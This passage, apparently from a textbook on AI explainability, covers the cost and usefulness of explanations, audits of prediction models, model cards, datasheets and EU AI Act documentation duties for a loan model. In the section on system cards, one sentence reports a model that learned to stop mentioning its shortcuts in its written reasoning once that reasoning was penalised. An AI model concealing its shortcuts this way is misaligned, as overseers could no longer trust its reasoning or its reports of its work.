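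Even the gain from relevance patching looks modest next to a simple alternative. A program that was given the rule's form, a decision tree, reached 76% to 79% by taking a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions, without using the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the internal methods, but the best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

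These results are a fair test of how well an automated observer can use such tools, but less so of attribution graphs used by experts. The circuit tracer used existing features made for Gemma 2, which may represent newly learned rules poorly, and the observer couldn't suppress a feature to test an idea. However, the task was easier than the one with the applicant's letter in an important way, because the ten fields had names and always included the relevant facts.

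Unlike the observer, which couldn't choose its ten cases, a lender can also choose what to ask the model. It can remove the two missed payments from the applicant's letter and run the model again, as it would for a counterfactual on boosted trees. Since the answer may depend on the exact wording and on chance, the lender would need to write several versions of the letter and run each one several times. If the model still refused nearly every time, the missed payments alone could not account for the refusal, whatever reason the model gave.

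## What an explanation costs and whether it helps

To test whether the missed payments caused the refusal, a lender might write ten versions of the applicant's letter that mention them and ten that don't, then run each version through the language model ten times. That takes 200 runs for one applicant, and someone has to write the letters. Computing an explanation for a boosted-tree model's refusal takes less than a second. Whether either explanation is worth producing depends on what someone can do with it.

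### When an explanation is worth demanding

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that explaining a decision takes time that people could spend on something else. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors usually don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. According to the paper, society tends to expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person making it, there is some reason to suspect a mistake, and someone could act on discovering one. A gambler who wins at roulette owes the casino no explanation, because the casino could do nothing with it.

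The refused loan applicant clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because an applicant may not suspect that the lender has recorded someone else's late payments against them until they read about late payments in the refusal letter. American credit law avoids this problem by giving every refused applicant a right to reasons, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake.

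Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to the standard that the law already applies to people. They say that requiring a smart toaster to explain why the bread is ready might stop a company from making it at all, whereas society may accept a slightly less accurate loan model so that it can check that the model doesn't discriminate. They admit that they had little data on what explanations cost.

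Beaudouin and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, divide the costs of explanation into seven kinds: design work, lost accuracy, storing records of decisions, revealing trade secrets, conflicts with aims such as security, less freedom to decide differently later, and slower innovation. They suggest rating each as low, medium or high and comparing the costs with the benefits, which grow with the harm a system can do. Someone investigating a serious accident should get a detailed explanation, while someone wondering why Netflix recommended a series needs very little.

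This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it assumes that explanations work. A useful explanation is more valuable when the stakes are high, but any particular explanation may still not help. Explanations also take time to read. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) cites interviews and diary studies in which people using media recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted explanations in daily use.

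### What each cost amounts to

Computation is the smallest burden in explaining predictions from tabular data. Explaining an image takes longer. LIME took ten minutes in 2016, though it would be much faster on current hardware.

Engineering costs more because developers have to plan for explanations in advance. A loan officer can usually give reasons when someone asks, so only the decisions that people question add cost. A lender that uses a learned model has to keep every application and the version of the model that scored it so that it can rerun the decision later. To explain decisions about images, developers may also need many training examples labelled with terms that users understand. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that this work burdens small companies most.

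The cost of expert time depends on how long it takes to check an explanation. Suppose the lender refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants a year, and an officer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each refusal, comparing the stated reasons with the file and rerunning the model on any corrected data. The checks take 500 hours a year and cost $30,000. If each took five hours, roughly the time it takes to read one attribution graph of a language model, they would cost $900,000.

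The lender could instead replace its boosted trees with the regression, but by the earlier estimate the extra mistakes would cost $100,000 to $400,000 a year. On these figures, it would do better to keep the trees and pay officers to check the explanations. An explainable boosting machine could be a better choice if it came close to the trees' accuracy.

Lost accuracy can matter far more in detecting criminal transfers. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that these transfers make up 1–2% of the world's GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of them. Banks give explainability as one reason they don't use better detection systems, so even a small improvement in detection could be worth more than the explanations. This assumes that no readable model would detect as much, which a bank can test on its own data.

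Explanations can also expose information that the lender or its customers want to keep private. A bank that explained its fraud checks in detail would help criminals avoid them. Keeping records for later explanations can conflict with privacy. European airports generally shouldn't store the data from automatic face checks, so a traveller whom the gate rejects may be unable to find out why. And a lender that wants to check whether its model uses other data as a substitute for race needs to know applicants' race, which it might otherwise never collect.

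Giving applicants a reason for a refusal also leads them to expect approval once they fix the problem. An applicant who pays down a credit card as advised may object if the lender has since tightened its standards and refuses again.

The table compares these costs for four kinds of model. The checking times for the scorecard and boosted trees are assumptions about the invented lender.

| Cost | Points scorecard | Boosted trees | Image network | Language model |
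|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for one output | Almost none | Under a second for Shapley values | About ten minutes with LIME in 2016 | 200 runs to test one fact in the letter |
| Engineering | A standard phrase for each input | Attribution software, a reference group and stored model versions | Images labelled with terms that users know | A list of facts to vary, in several wordings |
| Expert time to check one explanation | About a minute | About ten minutes | A specialist's second look at the image | About five hours for an attribution graph |
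| Accuracy lost by using a fully readable model instead | None | Often small | Large | Large for free text |
| Exposure | A few exact answers reveal every weight | Many exact answers allow a close copy | Stored images may identify people | Stored letters contain private details |

A lender can explain individual decisions made by a scorecard or boosted trees at a reasonable cost. With an image network or a language model, it can usually afford to test one suspected reason, but not to trace the whole calculation behind every output.

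### An audit through queries alone

Some faults in a model affect many people, so a lender can check for them once per model instead of once per applicant. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could do this kind of check. They used records from a large stroke trial to train a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and a neural network. Each predicted two outcomes (death within six months, and death or dependency at six months) from 25 facts about the patient.

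They then made three copies of each of these eight models and planted one flaw in every copy. One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a particular group, such as older patients with very high blood pressure. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The third raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above an arbitrary cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, without knowing which ones had flaws. It could write code and send data for made-up patients to the model it was auditing, but it got back only the predicted log-odds. A run took a median of 16 minutes and 12 rounds of calculation, and the longest took 32 minutes.

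In each run, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that imitated the model. The formulas reproduced the models' log-odds for later patients with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula that an analyst fitted. The typical error was 0.126 in log-odds, which would shift a risk of 20% by about two percentage points. The error was about twice as large for neural networks. The formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so they are easier for a program to test than for a doctor to read. Access to the weights of two neural networks barely improved the result.

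The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and in 23 of the 24 flawed models. The three unsuccessful runs all missed the same flaw, a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) in a logistic regression. This was the smallest of the reversals, since the original effect was only 0.29 in log-odds. Anyone with the regression's coefficients could have seen that this one was negative when it should have been positive.

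GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that were false or trivial. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The audit reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. The planted flaw was usually easy to pick out, though, because it came first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

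A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They knew which three kinds to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of problem. Most of the flaws were also large, so the study doesn't show how well such an audit would find a subtle fault that nobody had thought to describe.

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still be wrong about the world. GPT-6 Astra reported 601 unexpected relationships in the eight original models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for pairs of inputs picked at random.

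The study also weakens Doshi-Velez and colleagues' argument that a company can keep its model a trade secret while an investigator tests it for discrimination through queries. Someone who can submit unlimited queries and get exact scores can build a close copy of the model in 15 minutes. A lender could reserve that kind of access for a regulator.

### Early experiments on users

Even a cheap, faithful explanation is a waste of money if it doesn't help anyone make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference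 in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

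The extra numbers probably distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Participants who could see the coefficients also corrected the model's errors better in an experiment that asked for their own estimates before introducing the model. A lender could likewise flag unusual applications and have officers record a view before they see the score.

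These participants were members of the public, but experts can also fail to notice that a model is faulty. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on.

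Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit with the biased model could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

The heatmaps did contain a warning. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To recognise the warning, a clinician had to notice the highlighted area and realise that it had nothing to do with pneumonia.

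### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Explanations in a specialist's own terms may work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The explanations named visual features that dermatologists already use and showed where those features appeared in the image. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

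Everyone saw the images first without explanations and then again with them, so part of the gain may come from a second look. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because earlier studies found that doctors remember medical images poorly. The explanations also took effort to read. When they were present, eye-tracking recorded about a sixth more fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest.

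*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons showed a smaller gain from explanations. The table shows this result alongside the other two, as percentages of correct answers (balanced accuracy for the dermatologists).

| Users and model | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
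|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Dermatologists | – | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |

Wherever the two can be compared, the prediction changed accuracy more than the explanation did. Explanations added about one to three points, far too little to make up for the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

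Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments with 4,589 participants. People performed better with an AI system's predictions and explanations than with no support, but only slightly better than with the predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

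Some large trials are more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 members of the public classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Radiology reports are text, so readers can compare an explanation with the report's wording.

### Trust and correct decisions

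An explanation can make people trust a model more without helping them notice when it is wrong. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the two-input model with visible coefficients than in the eight-input black box, but they used its predictions no better. Across 51 studies of medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found that clinicians often had a better opinion of AI systems that came with attributions, but it was less clear that the attributions improved their decisions. Only eight of the studies had a low risk of bias.

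*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. When given written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to a wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. A company that measured only how often people accepted the AI's advice would have counted the inexperienced users' mistakes as successes.

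Language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read one written to persuade.

Having people or a language model rate explanations doesn't solve this problem. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations for qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.693. Automated ratings could save money on surveys, but they predict how good an explanation seems to people, not whether people decide correctly after reading it.

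*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, because few explanations let the person check the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers on a hard task, where reading the explanation saved a lot of work, but found no such effect on easy and medium tasks.

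Shapley values can show a loan officer that two late payments raised an applicant's predicted risk, and the officer can then check whether both belong to the applicant. This catches errors in the data, but the officer still can't check on the day of the application whether the applicant will default. The check also won't reveal that the model overestimates the risk for a whole group of borrowers. The officer can hardly learn this from experience, because nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

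The lender can measure the benefit by showing explanations to a random half of its officers and planting errors in some test files. If the officers with explanations catch 60 of 100 errors and the others catch 55, the lender can compare the value of catching five more errors with the cost of the extra reading time.

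## Recording a model's objectives, data and tests

An officer who checks explanations one at a time is unlikely to notice that a model overestimates the risk for a whole group of borrowers. The lender can detect this by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group, and others can learn of it if the lender records the results. The record can also include facts that nobody could work out from the finished model, such as why the lender wanted it and which applicants are missing from the data.

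Three publications from 2018 proposed ways to keep such records. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues) proposed a sheet for each dataset, like the one that comes with every electronic component and lists its operating characteristics and test results. *Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Leong and colleagues), a guide from the data company Immuta and the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, advised lawyers and data scientists on managing models that nobody can fully explain. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues) proposed a one- or two-page summary to accompany each trained model.

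### Objectives

Readers can learn from a record of objectives what the model is for and what would count as a failure. Burt and colleagues recommend starting every project with a written statement of the results the company wants and those it wants to avoid. Data scientists are usually best placed to describe what the model should achieve, and lawyers what could make the company liable. The invented lender might want fewer defaults from the same number of loans, and might want to avoid refusing applicants of one race more often than equally reliable applicants of another.

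The record should also name the people and systems that will use the model. Burt and colleagues warn about "undeclared consumers", which use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. If the lender's marketing department starts using default scores to choose whom to write to, the next change to the model will also change the mailing list, and nobody will have tested the effect.

A list of excluded uses shows which uses the developers' evidence doesn't support. One of Mitchell and colleagues' example model cards describes a network that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use because the people who labelled the photographs judged only physical appearance. A shop that wanted to measure its customers' happiness would therefore know to look for another model.

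The record should state what quantity the training algorithm optimised, because developers rarely care about that quantity alone. The logistic loss takes no account of money, so the lender has to state separately what each kind of error costs and how it chose its cut-off. How much an error matters also depends on whom it affects. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who run a surveillance system may worry most about the suspects it misses, while those under surveillance worry about false alarms. They recommend listing every error rate and stating which ones the developers prioritised.

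Burt and colleagues also want developers to record why they chose a particular type of model. Models are often opaque because someone chose an opaque type, such as boosted trees, over a regression. The record should give the reasons, the alternatives and the harm that mistakes could do, because more unknown risk is acceptable in recommending a film than in deciding a criminal sentence. A lender that recorded the accuracy of the interpretable models it rejected would also satisfy the weaker of Rudin's two rules.

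### Data

A datasheet records a dataset's origins and suitable uses as answers to a set of questions. Gebru and colleagues arrange the questions in seven groups: why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled the data, what others should and shouldn't use the dataset for, how the creators distribute it, and who maintains it.

Several of these questions would expose weaknesses in the lender's file. One is whether the data are a sample of something larger and, if so, whether the sample is representative. The lender's sample isn't, because it includes only people who received a loan. Another is how each case was labelled. One lender may count a single missed payment as a default and another may wait for three, so their models predict different events even if both lenders call the result "probability of default". Other questions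 cover missing values, known errors and whether the original data still exist in case someone needs to clean them differently.

Gebru and colleagues advise reading all the questions before collecting any data, since some answers are hard to recover later. When Gebru and colleagues tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies, they found that teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics in a separate section, so they moved those questions into the sections on collection, content and use. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. For example, a team that may not want to write that it broke a privacy law can still say whether it told people it was collecting their data.

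A datasheet describes the data at one point in time, and new applicants may differ from past ones. Burt and colleagues therefore recommend storing a statistical summary of the training data and comparing it with the data the model receives in use. If average card utilisation was 30% in the past loans and is 45% among this month's applicants, the lender should check whether the old test results still apply. Burt and colleagues also suggest retraining the model without each input in turn to find which inputs matter most and so should be monitored most closely.

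### Tests

A record of tests should let a reader judge whether the model works, and for whom. It should show that the developers tested the model on cases they hadn't used in training, since a flexible model can do well on training cases by memorising them. Mitchell and colleagues also want some test cases to be harder or less typical than those the model will usually be used on.

An average can hide poor results for some people, so a model card breaks the results down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it couldn't have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in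 the factories. A table with separate rows for women and Black employees would not have shown whether the company hired Black women.

Defining groups by several traits at once makes each group smaller. If a lender split 6,000 test loans evenly by four yes-or-no traits, it would have 16 groups of 375. A default rate of 10% in a group of that size typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, and real groups are rarely equal in size. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals as well as rates.

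Their other example card uses such a breakdown to compare two versions of a classifier that rates how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a problem users discovered for themselves after its release. The fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card for the first version might have revealed the problem sooner.

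Developers also need to set the pass mark before they see the results, or they can put it just below the model's score. Choosing which tests to report can also make a poor model look good. If a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. Burt and colleagues want a record of every test, including who ran it, at what stage and how the team responded. They also want a justification for the error rates that the company accepts, and instructions for taking the model out of service. They recommend that people outside the project review the work, with further reviews at least every six months, an arrangement they adapted from bank supervision.

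### System cards

Developers of large language models now usually publish a longer document, often called a system card, with each major release. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in 2023. A smile detector has one task, but people use a language model for thousands, so a system card reports tests of many abilities and many kinds of misuse. It also covers the filters and other safeguards around the model. Some system cards run to more than a hundred pages.

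The greater length leaves room to describe failures. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, documents the training run in which a penalty on written reasoning taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google never released the resulting model, so nobody outside the company could have learned about this by questioning it.

### A record for the loan model

The table is a short record for the lender's boosted trees. It assumes a file of 20,000 loans, which is more realistic than the 1,000 used earlier to show how the trees grow.

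| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimating the chance that an applicant for a personal loan of up to $10,000 will default |
| Excluded uses | Mortgages, business loans, marketing, applicants without a credit card |
| Quantity optimised | Logistic loss on past loans |
| Costs of error | $4,000 for a default, $1,000 for refusing a good customer; cut-off 20% |
| Origin of data | 20,000 loans made from 2021 to 2023 |
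| Selection | Loan officers approved all 20,000. They refused 9,000 other applicants, whose outcomes are unknown |
| Label | "Default" means three missed payments in a row within 24 months |
| Gaps | Only 60 training loans went to people with two or more late payments and utilisation above 70% |
| Known bias | In 2021, many borrowers were new in their jobs because of pandemic lay-offs |
| Separation | Training on 14,000 loans from 2021–22, one test on 6,000 loans from 2023 |
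| Pass marks, set 12 January 2026 | AUC of at least 0.75; average prediction within 1 percentage point of the actual default rate overall, and within 2 points for each group |
| Results, 2 March 2026 | AUC 0.79; predicted rate 9.8%, actual rate 9.1% |
| Under two years in job (1,200 loans) | Predicted 15.0%, actual 11.0% |
| Two years or more (4,800 loans) | Predicted 8.5%, actual 8.6% |
| Failure found | Overestimate for people new in their jobs; an officer reviews every refusal in this group until retraining |

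A reader can check the cut-off against the stated costs. A 20% cut-off is right if a default costs four times as much as refusing a good customer. If the lender's accounts showed that a default cost $9,000 and refusing a good customer cost $1,000, the cut-off should be 10%.

The reader can also see that the four-point error in the failed test wasn't bad luck. With 1,200 loans, an 11% default rate would typically vary by about 0.9 percentage points by chance. The refused applicant is in this group, having been in the job for one year. If the model overstated everyone's risk in the group by the same proportion, the applicant's 62% should be about 45%, which is still far above the cut-off. But a prediction of 25% for someone else in the group should be about 18%, and the lender would have refused a loan it wanted to make.

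The entry on gaps gives a reason to be cautious about the 62%. Only 60 past borrowers had a similar combination of late payments and card use, and officers had picked them from a larger group of similar applicants, perhaps because of something reassuring that the model's three inputs don't include. The default rate among those 60 may therefore be a poor guide to the applicant's risk.

None of this appears in the applicant's Shapley values, which would be the same whether the lender had tested the model on 6,000 loans or had not tested it at all.

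However, the record contains nothing about this applicant. It can't show that late payments contributed most to the refusal, so it gives the applicant no reason to check them and find that one belongs to somebody else. A model can pass every test and still refuse a person because of wrong data. Attributions can also expose a fault that tests miss because it is in both the training and test data. LIME exposed such a fault in the classifier that recognised atheist posts by the word "Posting".

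### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires this kind of record for high-risk systems, including credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the company that provides the system must write its technical documentation before putting it on the market or into service, and must keep the documentation up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and contain at least the items in the left-hand column, which condenses the Commission's *Annex IV* page. The right-hand column gives possible entries for an EU lender that built its own model.

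| Annex IV item | Loan model |
|---|---|
| 1. General description: purpose, provider, version, links to other software, hardware, user interface, instructions | Version 2, for personal loans, linked to the application website |
| 2(a). Steps in development, including outside tools and pretrained systems | The lender's analysts trained the trees with XGBoost |
| 2(b). Design: general logic, main choices and reasons, what the system optimises, trade-offs | Logistic loss; trees chosen because they make 100 fewer errors a year than the regression |
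| 2(c). How the software components fit together; computing resources | Data checks, then 300 trees, then the cut-off; one ordinary computer |
| 2(d). Training data, where relevant: origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Approved loans from 2021–22, with the definition of default |
| 2(e). Human oversight, including help with interpreting outputs | Officers see Shapley values and can overrule the model |
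| 2(f). Changes planned in advance | Retraining every year |
| 2(g). Tests: data, measures, possible discrimination, signed and dated logs and reports | The test of 2 March 2026 |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | A limit on queries, so that nobody can copy the model |
| 3. Abilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms, oversight | Overestimated risk for people new in their jobs |
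| 4. Why the performance measures are suitable | AUC checks the ranking of applicants; default rates check the size of the predictions |
| 5. Risk management system | Who looks for risks, how often, and what they do about them |
| 6. Changes during the system's life | The trees replaced the regression in 2026 |
| 7. Technical standards applied, or other solutions | A list of standards, once they exist |
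| 8. EU declaration of conformity | A signed copy |
| 9. Monitoring after release | Monthly comparison of predictions with defaults |

Annex IV covers nearly everything in a datasheet and a model card, and item 2(d) uses the word "datasheets". It goes further than either on oversight, security and what happens after release. The signed and dated test reports are especially useful because they make it harder to misrepresent the testing after a failure. Article 9, which governs the risk management system in item 5, requires testing against measures and thresholds that the provider defined beforehand, though Annex IV itself doesn't mention such thresholds.

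The documentation is for national authorities and for notified bodies, which assess products before sale. Article 11 doesn't require the lender to publish it or show it to a refused applicant, who must rely on the separate right to an explanation in Article 86. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

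### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. Article 1(40) of the regulation sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment and education. The original date was 2 August 2026.
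- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

According to Recital 40, lawmakers postponed the date because the technical standards and official guidance that companies need were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. Keeping to the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the lawmakers thought justified. Item 7 of Annex IV, for example, requires a company to list the standards it followed, which it can't do until those standards are finished. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to keep preparing, because the documentation duties haven't changed and take a long time to meet.

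The delay also enlarges the group of systems that may never need this documentation. The high-risk rules cover a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit of a product is on the market, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. A lender that started using its trees in March 2026 could therefore leave them unchanged and never write an Annex IV file. It might also argue that retraining the same kind of model on newer loans doesn't change the design.

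### How complete the records are

Most voluntary records omit the parts a cautious user would most want. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards that developers had posted by October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. About 43% of the models there had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program identified the sections in each card by searching for words that indicate them. The table gives the percentage of cards with each section, for all cards and for those of the 100 most downloaded models.

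| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Developers already have their training settings, so the section on training takes little work to fill in. Describing limitations is harder because developers have to look for faults and then publish them. The evaluation sections usually gave one overall result for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

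Writing a model card takes little time when the information already exists. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, described what was already known about 42 popular models that had short cards or none, and took an average of 40 minutes to write each detailed card. A developer who had never tested a model on different groups would need far longer, because they would have to run those tests first. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately compared with similar models, so a good card may also attract users.

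These cards date from before ChatGPT, and most came from individuals and small teams, but dataset documentation still shows the same pattern. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that documentation for public datasets was most complete on their uses and purpose, and least complete on how their creators had collected and processed the data. Documentation for the loan file that followed this pattern would describe the file's purpose at length and leave out the 9,000 refused applicants.

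Large, well-funded companies also leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names its main data sources. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects.

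The companies disclosed more about tests, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This omission is serious because a model trained on the test questions may be reproducing memorized answers. The loan record's entry on separation deals with this problem in one line because the lender knows every loan in its file. The developer of a language model would have to search trillions of words for copies and paraphrases of the test questions.

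The average was 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, says on its web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it changed the indicators for the 2025 edition and made several harder to satisfy. Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

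Records are often incomplete even in medicine, where companies need permission to sell a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence for AI devices it has authorised. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices came with no information about the demographics of the patients in their studies, and 91.3% with no assessment of bias. Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 15.5% had a summary that gave patients' race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which are respectively the shares of sick and healthy people that a test classifies correctly.

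These studies measure what the public can see. A manufacturer may have given the FDA results that the summary leaves out, so a missing figure doesn't prove that nobody did the test. But a hospital choosing between two devices still can't tell whether either one works on patients like its own.

Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders few ways to judge whether a device is fair. They present this as an untested hypothesis. Similarly, a lender could add fifty pages on software versions and staff responsibilities to the loan record, but a reader who wanted to know about applicants new in their jobs would still need the line with 15.0% and 11.0%.

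### Better templates

A template with fixed fields makes omissions visible. If every loan record has a line for results by group, readers can notice an empty line and ask about it. They are less likely to notice missing results that the lender never had to report. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which examined products approved in Japan, recommends making such fields compulsory. Manufacturers would have to give the demographics of both the training and the test patients, along with results for each main group. Where possible, they would also report results for each hospital and make of scanner. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes a 2023 US rule on health software, known as HTI-1, that required developers to tell clinicians which inputs an algorithm uses, how well it performs and what they had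 done about bias.

Templates also encourage people to fill space with standard text. Liang and colleagues found that software had copied about 85% of the sections on environmental impact word for word from a template. Among the 100 most popular models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model isn't meant for commercial products. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it where the model fails. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the work of answering the questions to make people think about their data. Automation suits facts that a computer can measure, such as energy use or the number of missing values, but a person still has to explain things like why officers refused 9,000 applicants.

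Some fields stay empty because the company lacks the data. A lender that has never recorded its applicants' race can't report results by race. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes this easier to fix by allowing companies to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in many more kinds of system. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and no other data, including artificial data, would be good enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

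### Keeping records current

A correct record becomes misleading if it isn't updated when the model changes. A card written for the first version of the toxicity classifier would give readers the wrong idea of the fifth. A model can also become outdated without changing. The lender's test used loans from 2023, and if interest rates or employment have changed since then, the AUC of 0.79 measures performance under conditions that no longer hold.

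Burt and colleagues recommend keeping an inventory of every model in use and setting up automatic alerts for changes in the data or the predictions. The company should save the alerts so that reviewers can see how staff responded to them. The lender could also store a digital fingerprint of the model with each record. This is a short code computed from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters even one leaf score. An auditor could then confirm that the model in use is the one the lender tested.

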